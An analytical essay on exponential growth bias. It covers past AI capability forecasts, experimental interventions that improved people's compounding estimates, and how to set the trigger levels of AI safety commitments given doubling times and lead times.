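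Todd also chose the comparisons, and he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he reports results that do not fit a pattern of underestimation. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and national income by now, and they were right. His forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

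### Forecasts that were too high

Predictions of imminent human-level AI have a long history of failure. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes forecasts by the economist Herbert Simon, who said in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected exponential growth in computing power to produce humanlike computers by about 2010. He accounted for compounding but was wrong to infer humanlike ability from faster hardware.

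AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

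*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is a more useful case because it contains dozens of specific predictions, and two of its creators graded them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the software benchmark in the table above in mid-2025, and the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, but its valuation was lower. Greenblatt had also thought that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, because companies were greatly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

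A forecast that extends a benchmark trend can also greatly overstate the work that AI will take over, even if it is right about the time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index. METR had already warned that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs.

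### Why the low forecasts were low

If forecasters neglected compounding, they would be nearly right over one doubling and increasingly wrong after that. They would also make smaller errors when forecasting a quantity that rises in a straight line. The clearest example is Todd's explanation of his own mistakes. He had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Treating equal additions as equal progress is the linear thinking that the laboratory studies found, and Todd did it despite following AI closely and knowing the trends. The flat solar projections and the superforecasters' eight-hour forecast also fit this pattern, though they could have other causes.

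A cautious bias towards the status quo is a different error. Cautious forecasters keep their predictions close to present values or the long-run average, whether or not the quantity compounds, and they will be wrong from the first year. Some AI forecasts fit this pattern. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and that he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. The experts of April 2026 had less excuse for using a seven-month doubling time, since METR had published evidence of faster growth in January. But caution does not explain why people expected public concern about AI to rise several-fold when it barely changed.

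People who expect an S-curve should forecast accurately at first and then too low, and they will eventually be right. The IEA's solar projections fit this pattern only in part, because they were low from the beginning. On the software benchmark, some forecasters who expected an S-curve predicted too high. They argued that scores usually rise quickly on the steep middle part of the curve, so they predicted nearly the maximum. Expecting a ceiling can therefore lead to low or high forecasts, depending on where the forecaster thinks the curve currently stands.

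Even careful extrapolations can be wrong when new methods and extra spending speed up progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra correctly compounded METR's trend to get just under 20 hours by December, then raised her estimate to 24 in case growth had sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours appeared in February, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. By March, she thought the best model's horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

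Another trend broke at about the same time. OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its models predict code after pretraining, the initial stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as prediction improves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The earlier trend was nearly linear, so anyone who extended it would have missed the change even without exponential growth bias.

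AI may be one of the causes of faster AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up AI research there. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If the estimate is right, the growth rate is rising, and even a forecast that compounds growth correctly at last year's rate will be too low.

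Exponential growth bias therefore accounts for some of the low forecasts, but probably not most of them. The large, well-documented misses came from outdated or changing growth rates and from wrong assumptions about subsidies, spending and new methods. Better arithmetic would have corrected Todd's mistake about percentages, but not Cotra's forecast, the revenue forecasts or the IEA's view of China.

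## Interventions to correct the bias

Researchers have tried to correct exponential growth bias by stating growth differently, by adding warnings, intermediate steps, feedback or graphs, and by teaching people to calculate compound growth. Most trials measured only whether estimates improved. Some also measured attitudes, usually towards Covid-19 restrictions, and a few looked at what people did with their money. Better estimates do not necessarily change decisions. British officials understood exponential growth by autumn 2020, but most of the UK still acted late.

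### Doubling times instead of growth rates

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The test ran on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and most of its shops. The students imagined a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease, which would grow by 26% a day without any measures and by 9% a day with hand-washing and social distancing.

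Half the students read these growth rates, and the other half read the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Within each half, some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, while others estimated how long it would take to reach 1 million cases. Schonger and Sele paid all the students a flat fee and asked them not to use calculators.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
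|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days without measures | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days with measures | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided in 30 days | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days until 1 million cases without measures | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days until 1 million cases with measures | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days gained by the measures | 50 | 60 | 50 |

For fast growth, stating the doubling time instead of the growth rate raised the median forecast 17-fold and cut the share of students who answered too low from 90% to 67%. Both medians were still far below the correct answer of about 1 million cases on day 30. Without measures to slow the spread, the imaginary country reaches the growth-rate median, about 15,000 cases, on day 12 and the doubling-time median, about 256,000, on day 24. An official who shared the typical belief would therefore see the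 level expected for day 30 arrive 18 days early if the briefing gave a growth rate, and six days early if it gave a doubling time.

The likely reason is that people can double a number in their heads, but few can multiply one by 1.26 thirty times. Going from 974 to about 1 million takes ten doublings, and the median answer of 256,000 corresponds to about eight. Someone with a spreadsheet would gain less from the change, but officials often hear such figures in meetings where nobody will use one.

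### Time gained instead of cases avoided

Officials usually need to know what a measure would achieve, and people are even worse at estimating that. Schonger and Sele define mitigation bias as underestimating the benefit of slowing exponential growth. Among the students who estimated how many cases would be avoided, 94% of those given growth rates and 87% of those given doubling times answered too low. Cutting the daily growth rate by about two-thirds, from 26% to 9%, reduces the number of cases after 30 days by almost 99%.

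Exponential growth bias does not fully explain mitigation bias. The number of cases avoided is the difference between the forecast without measures and the forecast with them, so a student who makes two low forecasts should also give a low estimate of the difference. Schonger and Sele compared students' estimates with this difference, using the roughly 100 students who estimated cases avoided before making the two forecasts. About two-thirds of those given growth rates, and three-quarters of those given doubling times, gave an estimate below the difference between their own forecasts. Correcting someone's forecast of an epidemic may therefore still leave them underestimating the benefit of measures against it.

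The students who estimated time did much better. When growth was expressed in doubling times, the median student in this group answered all three questions correctly. These questions are easier because the time needed to reach a fixed number is proportional to the doubling time. Reaching 1 million takes ten doublings at any speed, so it takes 30 days if the number doubles every three days and 80 days if it doubles every eight. Slower growth therefore gains 50 days.

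Although the median answer was correct, 36% of students underestimated the number of days gained even with doubling times. About half of people who guess without bias will guess too low, so the time questions removed the systematic error, but many individual answers were still wrong.

Asking about time also does not guarantee a good forecast when the growth rate is uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the AI experts on its panel when AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon. They expected this in 2030, more than two years later than their own short-term forecast implied. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, by contrast, the question specified the growth rate.

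### Warnings

Most of the Swiss students knew about the bias. At the end of the experiment, Schonger and Sele asked them how they thought other participants had answered the question about fast growth. Of the students who had estimated cases, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought most others had answered too low. Most of these students had made the same mistake themselves. They may have believed that the bias affected only other people, which would fit the overconfidence that Levy and Tasoff found.

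A specific warning just before the estimate seems to work better than general awareness. Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested one in late March 2020 for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, using Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants received no help in the experiment that found a 45.7% underestimate of recent growth. In the next experiment, half of the participants first read that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that American cases were doubling every three days.

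The warning partly corrected participants' memory of the past week. The curve they remembered bent upwards more than the control group's, though its overall slope was not clearly steeper. The warning also included the doubling time, which the control group did not get, so it is unclear whether the caution or the number helped.

### Forecasting in short steps

In their third experiment, Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. Half of the participants directly estimated the number of cases 15 days later, while the others first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher on average. Both groups had the same information, so the intermediate steps must have made the difference. Each step required only one doubling, which is easier to estimate than five doublings at once.

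Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment in November 2020 with 124 political science students in Germany. They expected less bias, since these students had recently taken mathematics at school and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 on 25 March. They then estimated the number on 9 April, which would be 1.6 million if cases kept doubling every three days. The group with intermediate steps gave estimates 142% higher on average than the control group's. However, Jäckle and Ettensperger had also told this group to double the number every three days, which the control group had to work out, so the result does not isolate the effect of the steps.

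Jäckle and Ettensperger also found a problem in the American data. Some participants gave very high numbers even for the first few days, which suggests that 10–15% of them had not read the questions properly or had answered at random. Such answers raise the average and can look like better understanding. The German data did not have this problem and still showed an effect of similar size.

*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) reports a third trial in which forecasting in steps helped. Participants in India saw case counts from an unnamed country and forecast the count 25 days ahead. Those who forecast in five-day steps gave final answers that were on average 3.6 times as high as the answers of those who forecast directly, even though nobody had told them the growth rate. But their average was still only about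 a fifth of the true number.

In all three trials, forecasting in steps raised forecasts roughly two- to fourfold. But in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria found no benefit from year-by-year forecasts of pollution. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more ready to understand exponential growth during the pandemic because it affected them personally. If so, forecasting in steps may help less with subjects that people find remote.

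### Feedback and ready-made forecasts

Banerjee and Majumdar compared short steps with three stronger interventions. They used American case counts from March and April 2020 but did not name the country, so that participants could not rely on what they knew about it. Participants saw counts of 338, 1,312 and 4,661 for days 0, 5 and 10, and forecast the count for day 35. They could earn a 50-cent bonus for coming within 5% of the true value.

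After each forecast, two of the groups received feedback showing the actual count and the size of their error, either as numbers or on a graph. Another group saw a range from a simple mathematical model before each forecast and was told that the true count had a 90% chance of falling inside it.

| Group | Participants | Average forecast for day 35 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 128 | 33,325 |
| Short steps | 137 | 118,844 |
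| Short steps, feedback in numbers | 121 | 495,668 |
| Short steps, feedback on a graph | 124 | 500,233 |
| Short steps, range from a model | 121 | 480,460 |
| True count | | 556,676 |

Banerjee and Majumdar measured bias as the share of the increase between day 10 and day 35 that a participant missed. The average bias was 94% without help and 77% with short steps. It was close to zero in the other three groups, and Banerjee and Majumdar concluded that feedback and model forecasts had eliminated it.

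That conclusion is too strong for the feedback groups. When they forecast day 35, they had just seen the true count for day 30, so they had to look only five days ahead, while the group without help had to look 25. A second measure in the same paper avoids this problem by averaging the errors over all five steps. On that measure, the feedback groups missed about 35% of each five-day increase, and the group that saw the model's range missed 47%. Feedback therefore kept errors from accumulating, but participants still underestimated the next step.

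This is still useful, because an official who receives a new count every few days is in much the same position as the feedback groups. To benefit, the official needs time to make several forecasts and see the results before deciding. The official also needs recent counts, which SAGE did not have in early March 2020.

People need no practice to use a model's forecast, but it moves their own predictions towards the model's whether or not the model is right. Banerjee and Majumdar do not claim that their model was the best, and they recommend that governments get such forecasts from epidemiologists.

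The researchers also checked whether participants gave low forecasts because they expected a vaccine or better management of the epidemic. Another group forecast a plain series of numbers that grew at a similar rate, with no mention of a disease. Their forecasts did not differ significantly from the short-steps group's, so beliefs about the epidemic probably do not explain the low forecasts.

### Graphs and their scales

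Exponential growth appears as a curve on a linear axis but as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal additions. Someone who extends that line with a ruler compounds the growth correctly without doing any arithmetic, although the numbers on a logarithmic axis are harder to read.

Studies of the two scales have produced conflicting results. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, thought this was because some studies asked people to read graphs and others asked them to make forecasts. They showed 95 students in Vilnius fictional Covid-19 curves for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, drawn on one scale or the other. About half studied foreign languages and the rest computer science.

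| Task | Correct on the linear scale | Correct on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say which of two periods had the larger increase | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

The linear scale was better for reading the graph, and the logarithmic scale for predicting which path a country would follow. A common error was to read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis as 500 instead of about 300. Computer science students did no better than language students, though they were more confident.

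The students then read two instructional slides and answered the questions again, with more labels and gridlines on the graphs. The slides about the logarithmic scale explained that each main label was ten times the previous one. On the first question, correct answers rose from 35% to 89% among the computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among the language students. On the linear scale, the students also forecast the number of Czech cases on day 10. The correct answer was 640, and the average forecast rose from 414 to 615 among the computer science students and from 282 to 406 among the language students.

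Mathematical education therefore made little difference at first but helped students learn from the training. If officials with little mathematical education resemble the language students, a short briefing on how to read a chart may not be enough for them. The size of the training effect is uncertain, however, because every student received the training and then saw a clearer graph. Some answers might have improved anyway when students saw the questions a second time. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also suggest that the slides may simply have made students pay more attention.

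Showing numbers instead of a graph can help too. *Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures* (2020), another online experiment on Covid-19, found less bias when participants saw earlier case counts as numbers than on a graph. Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects had also done worse with graphs in 1975. But in Banerjee and Majumdar's trial, feedback worked equally well as numbers or as a graph. People may see their exact error just as easily on a graph once somebody has pointed it out.

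### Calculators, payment and tutorials

In Levy and Tasoff's American survey, 185 people saw an interactive graph beneath each of 16 questions that followed the main ones. The graph showed how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rates, and users could choose the number of periods. These people did no better than the 384 who saw no graph. Levy and Tasoff suggest that calculators may partly explain this, since everyone could use one from the start.

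Paying people for accuracy has not eliminated the bias either. Levy and Tasoff paid for accurate answers, and so did Banerjee and Majumdar, whose participants could almost double their 55-cent fee with a good forecast. Both studies still found a large bias, but everyone within each study had the same incentive, so neither shows how much payment helps. Christandl and Fetchenhauer provide better evidence. The prizes they offered made participants slower but no more accurate.

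Calculators help people who already know what to calculate. In *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, Foltice (2025) asked 354 American adults what $30,000 in savings would become after 30 years at 10% interest. The answer is $523,482. The median response was $125,000 without a calculator and $300,000 with one. Foltice also asked what a $30,000 car would cost after 30 years of 10% inflation, which has the same answer. The median response was $120,000 without a calculator, the result of ignoring compounding, and $150,000 with one. More than half of the participants never produced a correct answer with the calculator.

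Foltice measured the bias with a number, θ, that describes how much growth a person expects:

expected growth = (simple interest)^θ × (compound interest)^(1−θ)

θ measures how much an answer underestimates compound growth. It is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an answer that ignores compounding, and negative for an answer above the true value. Before any teaching, the median θ on the 30-year questions was 0.95 without a calculator and 0.47 with one.

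Participants then took a 5- to 10-minute tutorial. One group tried different interest rates and periods in a spreadsheet, and the other learned the formula. Afterwards, the median θ fell to 0.13 without a calculator and to 0 with one. The share of correct answers with a calculator rose from about a third to 64%. The two tutorials worked about equally well. People who had never calculated a correct answer before the tutorial made large gains, which suggests that many had lacked a method rather than the ability to use one.

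As in Vilnius, there was no untrained comparison group. Participants also answered the same 30-year questions before and after the tutorial, and both tutorials included a worked example with $30,000 and a period of 32 years. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice or remembering the example.

### Changes in attitudes and decisions

Better estimates sometimes come with stronger support for action. In Lammers and colleagues' experiments, both the warning and the short steps increased support for social distancing. In the experiment with steps, a statistical analysis linked this increase to participants' higher forecasts. Working through the steps could also have made people more worried because they spent longer thinking about the epidemic.

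Jäckle and Ettensperger found a narrower effect. Their students rated four measures from 1 to 10. Those who received help were more supportive of limits on meeting other people, but not clearly more supportive of closing restaurants, requiring masks or moving some school teaching online. Testing four outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. After a simple correction for this, the result for contact limits would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects on the other three measures.

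In an experiment with real money, Banerjee and Majumdar gave participants 50 cents for each decision and let them invest any part of it at a return that depended on the American stock market. The average investment for day 35 was 45 cents without help, 31 cents with short steps and 15 or 16 cents with feedback. People who expected more cases apparently became more cautious.

However, the group without help faced a different decision, because it invested once for 25 days while the other groups invested repeatedly for five days at a time. The comparison between short steps and feedback is fairer, but participants with feedback also knew the true case counts. Caution also did not pay, because the stock index rose between mid-March and mid-April 2020. An accurate forecast of an epidemic is not enough for an investor to predict share prices, or for a minister to judge which restrictions do more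 good than harm.

The best evidence that an intervention can change a decision comes from a field experiment on pensions in rural China. Song (2020), in *Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions*, explained compound interest to some of the more than 1,000 households in the experiment, which raised their pension contributions by about 40%. The effect was larger for people who had underestimated compound interest than for those who had overestimated it, as one would expect if the explanation worked by correcting the bias. The explanation only partly corrected their misunderstanding, so people can evidently change a decision substantially before they learn to compound accurately.

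The Chinese households were deciding about their own money and could immediately act on what they had learned. A minister who orders a lockdown or a company that delays an AI model burdens other people, who may oppose the decision. Song's result makes it plausible that correcting the bias would affect such decisions too, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

### Who took part and how long the effects lasted

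The participants in these trials were students, members of the public who took part online, and households in rural China, not officials or working experts. Schonger and Sele's students, who most commonly studied law or medicine, may be the closest to future officials. *Intuition and exponential growth*, their second analysis of the experiment, describes the students as people who might one day hold elected office or become judges. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite a study in which professional ecologists read graphs more accurately with linear axes than with logarithmic ones. This suggests that scientific training does not remove the difficulty of reading a logarithmic scale, but the study did not try to correct forecasts.

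Officials might benefit less than students from these interventions because they can ask specialists to calculate the growth, or more because understanding the growth would help them question the specialists' assumptions. A trial could test this by giving officials the same forecast in randomly chosen formats and recording their estimates and recommendations.

Most trials tested people within minutes of the intervention. Foltice lists the lack of a later test as a limitation, and the Vilnius students answered the second set of questions in the same session. *Evaluating the Effect of a Low Cost Online Financial Education Program* is an exception. Clark et al. (2024) gave older adults short stories about compound interest, inflation and spreading investment risk, and surveyed them twice, eight months apart. The story about compound interest improved knowledge in the short term, but the one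 about spreading risk was the most effective in both the short and longer term.

Changes to standard reports and charts look more practical than one-off training, even though the tutorials produced some of the largest improvements. A tutorial is of little use if officials have forgotten it when the next epidemic begins, but they do not have to remember a lesson if their health ministry always reports doubling times.

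A systematic review could have shown how consistent these results are, but the one planned in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* does not appear to have been published. The reviewers had found about a dozen eligible studies by February 2022, judged them too varied to combine statistically, and planned to submit the review in June 2023. It would have covered only infectious diseases, excluding Song's experiment and the tutorials on savings.

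### Corrections that go too far

Several interventions made some people overestimate growth. When Schonger and Sele gave participants the doubling time for slow growth, the median forecast was 15,000 cases, slightly above the correct 13,000.

In Vilnius, the overestimates with the logarithmic scale were larger. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' figures imply an average forecast of about 1,100 Czech cases before the training, when the correct number was 640. They consider overestimating less harmful than underestimating in an epidemic, where it may be enough to notice that growth is exponential. But they point out that someone could choose the logarithmic scale to make a problem look worse, or the linear scale to play it down.

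After Foltice's tutorial, the median answer that participants gave to the inflation questions without a calculator was correct, but the average θ was −0.19. On the question about 10% inflation over 30 years, that θ corresponds to estimating a car's price at about $712,000 when the correct answer is $523,482. Since the median was correct, some participants must have overestimated by a lot.

In all of these cases, people overestimated growth that followed a known rule. Real growth can also slow down, and then even perfect compounding gives too high a forecast. In Banerjee and Majumdar's data, for example, the case count multiplied by about 3.55 between day 5 and day 10. If it had continued to do so every five days, it would have reached 2.6 million by day 35, nearly five times the true number. A participant who had learned to compound perfectly and applied the latest growth rate would have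 made a much larger absolute error than the people who received no help.

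## How early a trigger must be set

A short calculation gives the right level for a trigger, so setting one doesn't require a good intuition for exponential growth. The calculation requires three figures, all of them uncertain: the level at which harm becomes possible (H), the doubling time (T) and the lead time (L).

### The rule

A quantity that stands at X when the trigger fires will have grown to X × 2^(L/T) by the time the protections work. This must not exceed H, so

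X ≤ H × 2^(−L/T)

The exponent L/T is the number of doublings that fit into the lead time. If one doubling fits, the trigger should be set at half of H, and if two fit, at a quarter of H.

The lead time starts when the quantity passes the trigger, which may be well before anyone notices. It includes the gap between measurements as well as the time to analyse the results, decide and install the protections. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, takes one month to analyse the results and decide, and needs five months to install the protections. The lead time is then nine months, which is 2.25 doublings if the doubling time is four months, so the trigger should be set at 21% of H.

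In the worst case, capability passes 21% of H the day after a test. It has reached 35% by the next test and 42% by the time the developer decides. It reaches H five months later, just as the protections start to work.

A shop that sells ten units a day and waits nine days for deliveries should reorder when it has 90 units left. The shopkeeper can subtract because sales are steady. A drafter who treats capability the same way will take its current rate of increase and assume that it rises by the same amount every month. This gives a trigger of

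X = H / (1 + L × ln 2 / T)

In the example, that is 39% of H. Capability takes 5.4 months to grow from that level to H, so the protections arrive 3.6 months late. The table shows the same calculation for other doubling times, with a lead time of nine months.

| Doubling time | Correct trigger | Straight-line trigger | Time the straight-line trigger leaves | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5% of H | 32% of H | 4.9 months | 4.1 months |
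| 4 months | 21% of H | 39% of H | 5.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 7 months | 41% of H | 53% of H | 6.4 months | 2.6 months |

A drafter who takes the slope from the last two quarterly tests does even worse, because the average growth rate over the past three months is lower than the current rate. With a four-month doubling time, this drafter sets the trigger at 45%, which is reached 4.4 months too late.

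A trigger based on METR's original seven-month doubling time, instead of the more recent estimate of about four months, would be set nearly twice as high as it should be.

The developer can also shorten the lead time to seven months by testing every month instead of every three. This raises the trigger to 30% of H, so the developer can wait longer before acting.

### Pausing development

An AI developer can stop training stronger models while it builds protections, and if-then commitments allow for this. If the developer always pauses in time, the trigger only has to leave the four months needed to test and decide, so it can be set at 50% of H. The developer would then have to pause for two to five months to finish the protections, depending on how soon after the crossing it ran a test.

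This saves money if the danger never comes, but it relies on the developer to stop when stopping costs the most. A pause also leaves existing models in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of having a model in the world, which adds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause removes only the danger of advancing. If the existing model is already near H, the developer may have to restrict it too.

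### Errors in the figures

If a test reads 25% too low and the doubling time is four months, the trigger fires 1.7 months late. Random errors that make a reading too high can cause false alarms, and frequent testing makes these more likely because a single high reading is enough to set off the trigger. The developer could require a second test to confirm the result. But if that test comes three months later, the lead time grows to 12 months and the trigger has to drop to 12.5% of H.

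Repeating a test does not help if the test always understates what a model can do. A test that shows only half of a model's ability detects the trigger level one doubling, or four months, late, so the drafter should halve the trigger to 10.5%. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider gaps and limitations in their evaluations when they quantify the safety margin.

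Errors in the doubling time are harder to avoid because developers have to estimate it from the same imperfect tests. Suppose capability really doubles every four months, and a drafter compares two tests taken three months apart. If the earlier test reads 10% too high and the later one 10% too low, the doubling time appears to be 6.5 months. The drafter then sets the trigger at 38%, which is almost as bad as using a straight line. If the errors are reversed, the estimate is 2.9 months, and the trigger fires about three and a half months too early.

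With tests a year apart, the same errors give estimates between 3.6 and 4.4 months. But a longer record is slower to show that growth has sped up, as it recently has in AI. A drafter who is unsure which problem is worse can calculate the trigger from each record and use the lower result.

The rule also assumes smooth growth. If capability rises more than 4.8-fold between two tests, a model can go from just below the trigger to beyond H. The developer then learns of the danger only once the model is already dangerous, and still needs six months to decide and install the protections. A lower trigger guards against moderate jumps, but to guard against larger ones the developer has to test models during training or install the protections before it trains the next model.

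Growth can also level off. Suppose capability follows a logistic curve and would double every four months if nothing limited it. If the ceiling is twice H, the 21% trigger leaves about 12 months instead of nine. If the ceiling is 5% below H, capability never reaches H and the trigger is a false alarm. When the trigger fires, capability is doubling about every 4.5 months with the higher ceiling and every 5.1 months with the lower one. Test errors of 10% can easily hide that difference.

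Teichman and Zamir think responding forcefully to every new thing that grows fast would be overly cautious, and they recommend close monitoring instead. Monitoring works only if it leaves enough time to act on the results. In the example, a developer that waits two more quarters to see whether growth is slowing uses up six of its nine months.

### How much lead time to cover

Coastal planners also risk acting too early or too late. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, designed triggers for places in New Zealand where rising seas will make floods more frequent. They wanted communities to switch to a new plan, such as moving away from the coast, before severe floods became too common to live with. The table shows the levels they chose, each a number of floods in ten years. The warning and the trigger are based on smaller floods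 than the ones they are meant to anticipate.

| Stage | Yearly chance of such a flood today | Level that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, when planning begins | 18% | 5 floods in 10 years |
| Trigger, when the community changes course | 5% | 5 floods in 10 years |
| Harmful threshold | 1% | 5 floods in 10 years |

Stephens and colleagues put the chance of coming before the harmful threshold at about 80% for the early warning and about 50% for the trigger. They also found it hard to avoid the risk of adapting too early. A lower trigger would be more likely to come in time, but people would also be more likely to leave their homes years before they had to.

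An early warning can also help AI developers, who can prepare cheaply before committing to the full cost. If preparation cuts installation from five months to two, the lead time falls to six months and the main trigger can rise to 35% of H.

How certain a developer should be of acting in time depends on the costs of being early and late. Let C_early be the cost of each month that the protections are ready too soon, and C_late the cost of each month that they are late. Suppose the drafter is considering whether to allow one more month of lead time. The extra month wastes C_early if the work turns out to need less time than the drafter has already allowed, and saves C_late if it needs more. The drafter should keep adding months until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when

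probability that the allowed time is enough = C_late / (C_late + C_early)

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) applies this rule to weather forecasts, which help electricity grid operators decide how much reserve power to hold. In this version, users pay for each unit of protection and lose more for each unit they turn out to lack.

Suppose protections cost $1 million a month to run, and each month without them after H causes $10 million of damage. Being a month early wastes $1 million. Being a month late costs $9 million, which is the damage minus the $1 million saved on running costs. The drafter should therefore allow enough time to be 90% sure of finishing. If half of comparable projects took nine months or less and 90% took 13 months or less, the drafter should allow 13 months, which puts the trigger at 10.5% of H. Allowing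 nine months, which puts the trigger at 21% of H, would be right only if being early and being late cost the same.

When being late is much worse than being early, how early the trigger must be set depends on the rare projects that take longest. If being late is 99 times as bad, the drafter needs to allow enough time for 99% of projects to finish. If that is 20 months, the trigger drops to 3% of H. But a developer with records of ten projects can only guess how long the slowest 1% take.

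### Harm that cannot be undone

The cost rule assumes that a two-month delay is twice as bad as a one-month delay. This can be roughly true even when the harm is irreversible. If each unprotected month carries the same small chance of disaster, the expected loss grows in proportion to the delay.

The rule fails if the danger keeps rising after H. If the monthly chance of disaster doubled every four months along with capability, an eight-month delay would be three times as bad as a four-month one. The rule also fails if a single event does all the damage, such as the theft of a model's weights, because protecting the weights a month after the theft achieves nothing.

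The rule also minimises average costs over many decisions. A grid operator makes a new choice every day, so savings on other days can make up for occasional shortages, but a developer whose model causes a global catastrophe will have no later successes to offset it. And if the loss is too large to price, the rule requires near-certainty of acting in time, which no finite lead time provides. Somebody then has to decide what chance of being late is acceptable and set the trigger to match.

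Gan takes a similar approach, capping the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and reporting what customers give up without converting one into the other. One policy puts safety research first, then follows the development path the company would otherwise have taken, using the computing power that has become available in the meantime. If safety research is only just productive enough for the policy's guarantees to hold, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

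These figures depend on a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and nobody has measured how far safety research reduces the risk. But readers who disagree about the value of avoiding catastrophe can still use the same analysis, because it reports risk and cost separately.

### Where the bias enters

Exponential growth bias can affect a trigger when people set its level, when they estimate the lead time, and when they have to act on it even though the harm still looks small.

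A developer that acts on the day capability reaches the straight-line drafter's 39% trigger will still be 3.6 months late. Asking when capability will reach H may be safer than asking how large it will be in nine months. When Schonger and Sele gave students doubling times, 67% forecast too few cases, but only 21% of those asked about time overestimated how long the epidemic would take to reach 1 million. A commitment could therefore require action when H is nine months away at the most recently measured doubling time, with a spreadsheet used to calculate the corresponding percentage.

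The bias can affect the lead time because protections have to work against the model that exists when they are finished, not the one that set off the trigger. In the example, the model has reached H by then. An engineer who extends the slope from 21% in a straight line would plan for a model at 54% of H. The developer would then have to strengthen the protections, so the real lead time would be longer than planned. Ordinary optimism about schedules has the same effect.

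The lead time is even harder to estimate if researchers still have to invent the protections. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to reduce the final model's monthly risk by a factor of about 57, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all the company's computing power. If those 17.2 months replaced the five months of installation in the example, the trigger would drop from 21% to about 2.5% of H. If the research were half as productive, the trigger would be about 0.1% of H. At such low levels, the developer might as well start immediately.

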